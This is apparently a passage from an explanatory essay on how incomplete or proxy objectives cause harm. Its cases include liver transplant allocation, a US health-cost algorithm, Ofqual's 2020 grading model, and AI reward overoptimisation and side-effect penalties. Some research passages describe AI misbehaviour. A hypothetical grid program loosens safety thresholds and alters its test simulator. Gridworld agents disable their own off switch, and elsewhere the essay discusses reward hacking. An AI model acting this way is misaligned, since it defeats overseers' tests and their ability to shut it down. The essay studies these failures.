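The scheme was due for a five-year review, and in April 2025 the seven patient groups asked for both the cap and the weight given to age to be reconsidered. PSC Support's *NLOS* gives the charity's response to a draft of the review's report that September. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties. By the charity's account, the draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life if suitable ones can be found. It also recommended that age no longer enter the calculation as an unadjusted variable, that patients be able to appeal against their priority, and that there be a public tool for calculating it.

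These changes would remove much of the disadvantage for younger patients, but they wouldn't bring back the value that the cap removed. If a new score ignored age, two equally ill patients would rank about equally whether they were 30 or 65, and the 30-year-old would get no credit for the extra decades of life. Many people would consider that fair, but it is a different aim from getting the most years of life out of each liver.

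The review has finished. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced at the end of 2025 that the work was moving into implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe co-wrote *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023), the critics' reply in *The Lancet*. The recommendations had not yet been carried out at the time of the announcement. PSC Support complained that the health service had left earlier agreed adjustments undone for more than five years, so patients may have to wait some time for these.

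### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

The British developers lacked the data they needed. The designers in an American case from 2019 had better data available but still chose a target that left out much of what mattered.

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. To choose the patients, they used commercial software that predicted each person's medical costs for the coming year from past insurance claims, without using race as an input. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were, using the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital.

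The program automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost. At that score, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients, 4.8 on average compared with 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but a Black patient cost the system about $1,800 a year less than a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. People run up smaller bills when they can't get time off work or a lift to the clinic, when they distrust doctors, or when their doctors order less for them. The program had learned this pattern correctly, and a hospital that read low predicted cost as low need would give even less help to people who were already getting less care.

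Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also tested the effect of changing only the target by training two models on the same inputs, one to predict total costs and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7 per cent under the second. The company that sold the program then worked with them on a target that combined health and costs, which reduced the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

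The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor receives few diagnoses, so the count may still understate how ill some Black patients are. Predicted cost could be the right target for an insurer that only wants to plan its budget, but it became a bad one when hospitals used it to decide who needed a nurse.

### Why a check of the inputs misses it

In both cases the value was lost in the target, which stopped at five years in the transplant score and recorded money in the American program. Officials who check a system for unfairness often start with its inputs, and here they would have found little to worry about. NHS Blood and Transplant publicly listed age among the factors, and readers who knew that the score measured benefit would naturally assume that youth counted in a patient's favour. The American program left out race, which may have looked like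 a safeguard. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the target often matters more for fairness than the inputs do, although public discussion concentrates on the inputs.

A better check is to take people with equal scores and compare them on what the designers care about, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness. This needs data on the construct, or on something closer to it than the target. For livers, such data would have to follow patients for decades, and the cap was introduced because they were missing. But in 2015 the patient group worked out from the score's definition alone that it would disadvantage younger patients.

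## Why can harder optimisation make an omission worse?

The liver score left out every year of life after the fifth. The harm from such an omission depends partly on how hard the system optimises. A surgeon who treats a score as one consideration among many can still give some weight to the missing years, but a program that searches the whole national list for the highest score gives them none. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically what happens when a system pursues an incomplete objective for as long as it can make progress.

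### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world with L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Total value, or *utility*, rises whenever any attribute rises. But the attributes compete for limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum. The designers write an objective that includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The system then changes the world bit by bit, within the resource limit, to raise this objective towards the highest value it can reach.

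Their Theorem 1 is that if the process settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. The proof is that if an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective mentions. This would raise the objective, so the process can't have settled.

The attributes that the objective leaves out fall because they use resources. The proof doesn't require a hostile system, or an objective that is wrong about the attributes it mentions.

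An attribute at its minimum may cause little loss of utility if that minimum is tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be *compact*, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimisation leaves utility below any given level. If it doesn't hold, a system can fully optimise at least one incomplete objective while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

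Diminishing returns are the most natural way to meet the condition. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes than the unit before.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement is harder and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective.

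The following numbers adapt their example. No attribute can fall below zero. The service starts by showing posts in chronological order, which gives 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The squares of these values add up to 100, and utility is 16. The system then raises revenue and engagement, keeping them equal to each other. Diversity and well-being fall, also staying equal to each other, so that the squares still add up to 100.

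| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value possible, and then falls to 14.1, but a manager who watched only the objective would see steady progress throughout. At the start, another point of revenue or engagement reduces diversity or well-being by only a seventh of a point. When all four attributes are at 5, the reduction is a whole point, and in the second-last row it is seven points. The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the objective and lowers utility by almost 2.

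Whichever two attributes the designers choose, utility ends at 14.1. An objective with only one attribute would end at 10, one with three at 17.3, and one with all four at 20. Leaving out a single attribute would therefore still improve on the starting utility of 16, because in this example an attribute can't fall below zero. If no attribute could fall below 2, the original two-attribute objective would also improve on the start, ending at 17.6. Designers can therefore prevent much of the damage by writing a minimum standard into the system as a constraint, but only for attributes that they have thought of and can measure at least roughly.

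### Slack, shared gains and early stopping

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the system gaining something when it lowers an unmentioned attribute. This may be false. If a service loses advertising revenue when unhappy users leave, it has to maintain some user well-being to earn money. It will then keep well-being at the level that brings in the most revenue, which may be lower than users would like but is not the minimum.

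The service may also start with unused resources. If it started with 1, 1, 5 and 5, the squares would add up to only 52, and the system could raise revenue and engagement to 5 without taking anything from the other two. Utility would rise from 12 to 20. This may be why crude targets often work well for a while after an organisation adopts them. The harm starts when the unused resources run out and the system keeps raising revenue and engagement by taking from the other two.

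Stopping early would also help, since utility is higher than it was at the start at any point before the second-last row of the table. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the objective is 10 at the best point and keeps rising after it. Someone has to check the omitted attributes from time to time, and the designers would probably have included them if they were easy to check.

### What revising the objective can achieve

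The designers could also change the objective as they go, or switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an off switch alone guarantees little. If people know nothing about how the system will act, it might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react. The best result they can guarantee is no gain at all, by switching it off immediately.

They assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it wastes no resources and lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this raises the objective. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase takes. In the worked example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being.

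By Theorem 3, if the objective mentions the J most sensitive attributes, any sufficiently small efficient step that raises the objective also raises utility. A person who reviews the objective at regular intervals can repeat such steps, provided the system doesn't change the world too quickly between reviews. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. In the example, this happens when all four attributes are at 5, which is the best state, and the person should then switch the system off.

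If the system can also hold every unmentioned attribute constant, regularly revising the objective leads to the best possible state from any starting point, as long as the objective in each round mentions the most and the least sensitive attributes. Penalties for changing the world are meant to keep the unmentioned attributes constant.

These results are encouraging, but the revising is demanding. The person doing it must know at each review which attributes matter most at the margin, including those nobody has measured, and must have the power to act on that knowledge. The patient group that objected to the liver score's cap had the knowledge but couldn't act on it.

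### Earlier work on measures and incentives

The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains four kinds that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In the *regressional* kind, the measure is partly noise, so the top scorers are partly lucky. In the *extremal* kind, a relation that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point and worse beyond it. In the *causal* kind, the measure and the value have a common cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words doesn't make an answer more informative. In the *adversarial* kind, the system being optimised manipulates the measure.

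Gao and colleagues compare the omission of a valued attribute to the extremal kind. They also show that simple noise can't produce a rise and fall like the one in the table. If the measure is the true value plus well-behaved noise, picking higher scores still improves the true value, though by less than the increase in score.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model in 1991 of employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Bonuses for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so a fixed salary can be the better contract. A teacher whose pay depends on test results, for example, has a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) relates this work to writing objectives for AI. The comparison suggests that weakening incentives and stopping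 an optimisation early can both be sensible responses to poor measurement.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract. People leave things out of contracts because they make mistakes, because drafting is expensive, or because some terms are too hard to enforce. Designers leave attributes out of objectives for much the same reasons. When a contract between two people doesn't cover a situation, courts, customs and the wish to do business again often fill the gap. An optimising program has no equivalent unless someone builds one in.

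### Measuring over-optimisation in language models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Its score is a proxy objective for what people prefer, and researchers can measure how far a developer can optimise it before the answers get worse.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the cost of human judgements by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, although the smaller models' scores kept rising.

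They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which records how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started. In one method, *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score then follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first and β how quickly the improvement is lost. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For *reinforcement learning*, which changes the language model itself, the formula is R = d(α − β log d). The researchers had found the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

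Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the damage. A penalty for moving away from the original model did no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculated that, under their assumptions, k rounds of retraining the reward model on fresh data would add βd log k to the final score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. Retraining affects only the part of the problem captured by β, not the noise.

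Later work suggests the pattern is general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

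How much more data would help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the largest achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more improvement and risks doing harm. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

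Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score when the labels had no errors, and about 95 to 96 per cent when they were noisy. A formula that used log M instead of the square root did almost as well, and did slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the benefit of data grows slowly than that it follows this exact curve.

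### An accurate judge can be a bad teacher

Choosing the reward model that best agrees with people on a test may not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a creative writing experiment in which language models were trained as judges to compare two stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons.

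In one case, the judge and the writer each had 4 billion parameters. Training had raised the reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60 to 83 per cent. The writer trained by this reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, on a scale like the one used for chess players, then fell to 501. A writer trained by the original judge, with 60 per cent agreement, was rated 542 at the same point. The writer trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

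The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge was a verdict-only model too, so it might favour judges of its own kind, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the experiment shows that testing a judge on existing stories can't settle how it will behave once a writer has learned to score well with it, because the writer is then producing stories unlike those in the test.

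A more basic limitation of all these experiments is that the gold standard is itself a model, so they measure how far a small model departs from a large one. They can't detect values that the people who supplied the original preferences failed to express.

### Mistaking a means for an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how a small error in an objective can cause misalignment even when the objective omits nothing that matters. The error is rewarding a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself.

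Their example has three states, which can be illustrated by adapting another of their examples, a program that treats obsessive compulsive disorder. In each period, the program is waiting for a patient, holding an exercise session or completing a cure. Waiting is worth 0, a session is worth −1 because it is unpleasant, and a cure is worth 100. After a cure, the next patient takes 100 periods on average to arrive. If the program cures everyone it can, each cycle averages 102 periods and is worth 99 in total, or 0.97 per period.

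Now suppose that the designers score a session as +2, because sessions lead to cures. This is an error of 3 points on a scale that goes up to 100. Under the new score, curing patients earns 102 points in 102 periods, or 1 per period, while holding sessions with the same patient forever earns 2 per period. A program that maximises the score will therefore never cure anyone, and the true value will be −1 per period, the worst possible result.

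Marklund and colleagues prove this for any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, if the final goal is valuable enough and is reached rarely enough. They say an environment is vulnerable when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and some states that lead to them have little value of their own but are easy to stay in.

The error can easily arise when a system learns from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Standard methods of learning a reward assume that people choose what they find rewarding now, so the system can wrongly infer that the person who wants to be healthy likes vegetables. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on its way to a key and stayed there.

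The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems. A provider would also notice a therapy program that never cured anyone and would correct the score, although the corrected version might get stuck on another intermediate step. Still, the example shows that the size of an error in the objective is a poor guide to the size of the harm.

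### Systems with many more options

The housing office's program can choose from only twenty lists of tenants, which limits the damage it can do. Marklund and colleagues (2026) consider systems that can bring about a vast range of outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective based on outcomes will do worse than one that acts at random, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they value.

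In one hypothetical case, a program maintains the software of an electricity grid and scores well if there are few outages and the code passes its simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent program would probably not get any such change accepted. The designers could forbid this trick once they had thought of it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

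The main theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether the next one is. Marklund and colleagues also consider a case in which similar outcomes share the same value, and argue that the system would still need an enormous amount of information. Human values are surely more regular than either case allows, and a system that could exploit this regularity might need far less.

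They also prove a result that parallels the rise and fall in the recommendation example. However little information the designers can give, optimising some objective to a limited extent improves on the starting point, provided that the options open to an uninformed system are not all equally good. Limiting the system also limits how much good it can do, so they would prefer one that keeps learning what people want while it works. They don't establish when such learning would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for regular revision doesn't answer this question, because it requires the system to change the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

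## What does a system give up when its goal is stability?

Giving a system a stability objective is one way to protect values that its objective would otherwise leave out. Keeping the world close to how it was preserves good things that nobody thought to write down, but it also preserves bad things and may prevent changes that people want. In 2020, England's exams regulator used such an objective to grade a whole year group of pupils, and withdrew the grades within days.

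### Grading without exams

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. These included A-levels, which pupils in England usually take at 18 and universities use to select students. A-level grades run from A* down to E, and a U is a fail. The education secretary instructed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to ensure as far as possible that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

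Ofqual (2020), in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, describes how it did this. Teachers sent in two judgements on every pupil in every subject: the grade the pupil would most likely have got in the exam, and the pupil's rank among everyone at the school taking that subject. For most classes, the model used the ranking and ignored the grade. The construct was the result each pupil would have got in the exam, but the target was a predicted spread of grades for the school, based mainly on its past results.

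### How the model worked

The model began with the school's record in the subject. In Ofqual's worked example, a school had 89 results over three years, and 74.2 per cent of them were a C or better.

It then adjusted this record for changes in the pupils' ability, which Ofqual measured by their average score in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. Ofqual divided past pupils nationally into ten bands by GCSE score and calculated the share of each band that had got each A-level grade. In the example, 94.5 per cent of the top band got a B or better, compared with 4.1 per cent of the bottom band. Ofqual used these rates to predict grades for the school's past pupils and for this year's. The record changed only by the difference between the two predictions, so a school whose pupils usually did better than their GCSEs suggested kept that advantage.

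The formula is

P_kj = c_kj + r_j (q_kj − p_kj)

where

- P_kj is the predicted share of this year's pupils at school j who get grade k or better;
- c_kj is the share of the school's past pupils who got grade k or better;
- q_kj is the share that the national rates predict for this year's pupils;
- p_kj is the share that the same rates predict for the school's past pupils;
- r_j is the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, either this year or in the past, whichever is lower.

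In the example, the share of pupils given a C or better is 74.2 + 0.89 × (68.1 − 62.6) = 79.1 per cent. The school had 35 pupils that summer, so the model gave a C or better to the first 28 in the teachers' ranking, the whole number closest to 79.1 per cent of 35. It gave the pupil ranked last a U.

In a final step, Ofqual put all the pupils taking a subject on one national scale and moved the grade boundaries to match its national prediction.

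Past results are a poor guide when there are only a few of them, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the past entry:

n = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ this year's pupils + 0.5 ÷ past pupils)

If n was below 5, pupils got the grades their teachers gave them. Above 15, the model alone determined the grades. Between 5 and 15, the weight on the teachers' grades was (15 − n) ÷ 10. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past pupils had an n of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30 per cent of the predicted spread.

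### The pupil ranked last

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils a year for a subject. Two failed in 2017, one in 2018 and none in 2019, so 3 out of 60, or 5 per cent, failed over the three years. This year's pupils have the same spread of GCSE scores as their predecessors, so q and p are equal and the model makes no adjustment. With an n of 30, the class is too large for the exception. The model predicts that 95 per cent of the class will get an E or better, so 19 pupils pass and the one ranked 20th fails.

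The quality of this pupil's work makes no difference. His teachers may think that everyone in the class deserves at least a C, but the model doesn't use their grades for a class of this size. If he had worked harder and overtaken the pupil above him, she would have failed instead.

He would pass if the predicted share of passes reached 97.5 per cent, because the model would then round the number of failures down to zero. If nine in ten pupils have GCSE records, reaching that share would take GCSE scores from this year's class good enough to raise the national prediction by about 2.8 percentage points. Ofqual's final step could also give him a pass, but only if the national boundary for an E fell by half a grade.

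The same thing happens with the top grade. If the school got only one A* in those 60 results, the predicted share is 1.7 per cent, or a third of a pupil in a class of 20. Without an adjustment, its best pupil can't get an A*, however able she is.

These results follow from the objective. The ranking shows how pupils compare with one another, but not how good the class is as a whole. The model estimated that from the pupils' GCSE scores and the school's record, so if this year's pupils were better than those suggested, their grades could not reflect it.

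### The grades and their withdrawal

Teachers had submitted about 718,000 A-level grades, and the model lowered 39.1 per cent of them. It lowered 35.6 per cent by one grade and 3.5 per cent, about 25,000 grades, by two or more. It raised just over 2 per cent and left the rest unchanged.

After protests from pupils and schools, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades within days and replaced them with the teachers' assessments. In 2019, 25.2 per cent of A-level results in England were A or A*. In 2020, the share would have been 27.6 per cent under the model, but it rose to 38.1 per cent with the teachers' grades.

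### The case for keeping results stable

The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a single year, which is an argument for Ofqual's attempt to keep results stable. According to the research that Ofqual reviewed, teachers get about half of their pupils' grades right, overestimate about a third and underestimate a sixth. In interviews, almost all teachers told Ofqual that they had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. Each prediction may be reasonable, but some pupils have a bad day every year, so national results based on these predictions will be too high.

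Teachers also differ in how generously they grade. Ofqual could not train them to a common standard because schools were closed and it had only weeks. Using their grades unchanged would have put the pupils of a realistic teacher behind those of an optimistic one. It would also have disadvantaged people who took A-levels in 2019 or would take them in 2021, since they compete with the 2020 group for university places and jobs.

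Relying on the ranking was sensible too. People tend to be better at comparing two pupils than at judging one pupil against an abstract standard. In the studies Ofqual cites, teachers' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.76 to 0.85, so teachers ordered their pupils well even when the grades they predicted were too high.

Ofqual tested the model by comparing its predictions for 2019 with the actual results. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, the prediction was within one grade for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. However, the comparison depends on the ranking being correct, and teachers had never had to rank pupils for this purpose before. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard for a pupil whose university offer requires an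 A. An average also doesn't show which pupils the errors affect. A model that predicts pupils will do about as well as their predecessors will make its largest errors on those who would have done much better or much worse.

Ofqual also compared results across social groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. This is some reassurance that the hurried new method did not widen the gaps between rich and poor pupils or between ethnic groups. But Ofqual judged the model against the gaps of earlier years, so a model that reproduced those gaps exactly would pass, even if they were partly unjust. Ofqual expected the gaps to persist, because a school whose intake hadn't changed would get much the same results as before.

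The exception for small classes made grading less fair between schools. In Latin, where 72 per cent of schools had small classes, the share of A and A* grades was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics, where 9 per cent did. At fee-paying schools, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points from 2019, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual notes that such changes vary between types of school every year, but small classes at fee-paying schools probably explain part of the difference. Ofqual could have kept the national total down by lowering the grades of large classes further, but decided not to because those pupils would have been disadvantaged by the leniency towards others.

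Keeping national results roughly steady seems a defensible aim, but enforcing it school by school caused problems. Yet lowering every school's grades by the same amount would have punished schools that had graded honestly. Without exams, the only evidence of a class's ability came from its teachers, its GCSE scores and its school's history. Ofqual chose the evidence that nobody could inflate, which meant that nobody could improve it either.

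### Penalising an AI agent for side effects

Researchers have tried to build similar caution into AI agents, programs that act step by step to earn a reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed discouraging agents from having large effects on their surroundings, and noted that designers would need a baseline for measuring change.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that must cross a room as quickly as possible when there is a vase on the shortest path. If its designers reward only speed, it will break the vase. They could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything a robot might damage. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a general penalty for change, so that at each step the agent receives

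r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets how much this matters. The penalty should be large enough to make the robot walk round the vase, but not so large that a robot told to make an omelette refuses to break eggs.

A simple choice for d is to check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This works badly, because any irreversible change gets the maximum penalty. An agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

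d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 0 if the agent can't reach x, and in one version it falls as the number of steps needed rises. Because of the "max", the agent is penalised when states become harder to reach but is not rewarded when states become easier to reach.

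If the only things that can change in a world are vases, and broken vases can't be repaired, breaking the first one puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. The penalty is clearly higher for three broken vases than for one, but almost the same for 100 as for 99, even though the owner may miss the last vase most. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people.

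Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use goals instead of states. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could still achieve each of these goals afterwards, and pays a penalty if the answer differs from what it would be after doing nothing:

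penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here Q_i(s, a) is the most that the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task, λ sets how cautious the agent is, and the scale is the sum of all the Q_i(s, ∅). This is *attainable utility preservation*.

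Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals and could earn a reward of 10 on each if it did nothing now, so the scale is 20. Breaking a machine would reduce the reward it could earn on the first goal to 4. The penalty is 6, or 0.30 after dividing by the scale. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, this lowers the agent's reward by 0.20. An agent that earns 1 for completing its task will go round the machine if the detour lowers its reward by less than 0.20.

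The auxiliary goals can even be random. Turner and colleagues found that five were enough in one of their tests, although none described the damage to be avoided. They attribute this to many goals depending on the same things. A broken machine, for example, interferes with almost anything someone might want to do in a factory, including whatever the designers forgot to mention.

### What should the agent compare the world with?

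Both measures need a baseline, and much of the agents' odd behaviour in the experiments came from that choice.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | how it was when the agent began | The agent stops changes that others are making |
| Inaction | how it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The comparison misses delayed effects unless the agent also looks ahead |

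Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square, which it can do without touching the sushi. Both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the dish off the belt when the baseline was the starting state. Nobody can restore the sushi once the customer has eaten it, so the agent avoids a penalty by keeping it from the customer.

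The inaction baseline solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from breaking at the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so every further step with it intact counted as a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to break.

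With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalised only once for each change, and neither problem occurred. Delayed effects can still escape the penalty. When an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would no longer prevent it. The agent therefore simulates what would happen if it did nothing more, both with its latest action and without it.

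Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests. An ordinary agent irreversibly pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. Attainable utility preservation avoided these side effects and passed the other two tests when it used a stepwise baseline and simulated the future. When the researchers changed only the baseline, to the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a worker. A version that learned without simulating the future still disabled the switch, because shutdown would not have come until two steps later.

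These experiments from 2018 and 2019 are best read as demonstrations. The researchers built most of the gridworlds to isolate a particular fault, so passing them shows that an agent is free of those faults. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the exact form of relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) went further by using SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks while avoiding many, but not all, side effects. SafeLife is still a simulation, however, and contains no people who might want things to change.

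### When improvement counts as a disturbance

In the example with two auxiliary goals, breaking a machine reduced one figure from 10 to 4. If someone were about to scrap a useful machine, and the agent could raise the figure from 10 to 16 by saving it now, the difference would again be 6, so the penalty would again be 0.20. The agent would let the machine be scrapped unless its task included saving machines.

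Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalise increases as well as decreases in what an agent is able to achieve. An agent that will be switched off if it does nothing can greatly increase what it is able to achieve by disabling the switch, and when they penalised only decreases, the agent did so. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with the inaction baseline, and acknowledge that a penalty on all differences can hold back desirable change more than a penalty on decreases. These penalties don't easily produce an agent that is free to improve things and also accepts being switched off.

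Ofqual's model had a similar fault. The regulator wanted to know what would have happened if the exams had gone ahead, which resembles the inaction baseline. It estimated this from each school's past results, with a correction for GCSE scores. If a school had improved since then because of a new head teacher or better lessons, the model treated the improvement as an error in the teachers' grades and removed it. In the invented class of 20, failures had fallen from two to one to none, but the model gave one student a failing grade.

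A system that maximises an incomplete objective may sacrifice whatever the objective omits, while one that pursues only stability keeps the omitted things roughly as they are. This suits people who are content with their situation or have a lot to lose, but it does much less for a pupil at a school with a poor record.

### Proposed repairs

Ofqual considered giving credit to schools whose results had been rising, but decided against it because few trends last. In an analysis of GCSE results, 90 per cent of schools were stable in 2015 and 2016, and only 0.8 per cent improved by more than the national average in both years. For most schools, a model that extended the trend would have been extrapolating from luck, and the fall from two failures to none in a class of 20 could easily be luck too. Giving credit only to rising schools would have avoided directly harming the others, but it would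 have raised grades for improvements that might never have happened.

Giving more weight to the teachers' grades would have recognised real improvement, but it would also have preserved the teachers' optimism. An exam could add new evidence, and Ofqual arranged a series for the autumn. A pupil who failed because of the ranking could then show what he knew, though too late for a university course that started in September.

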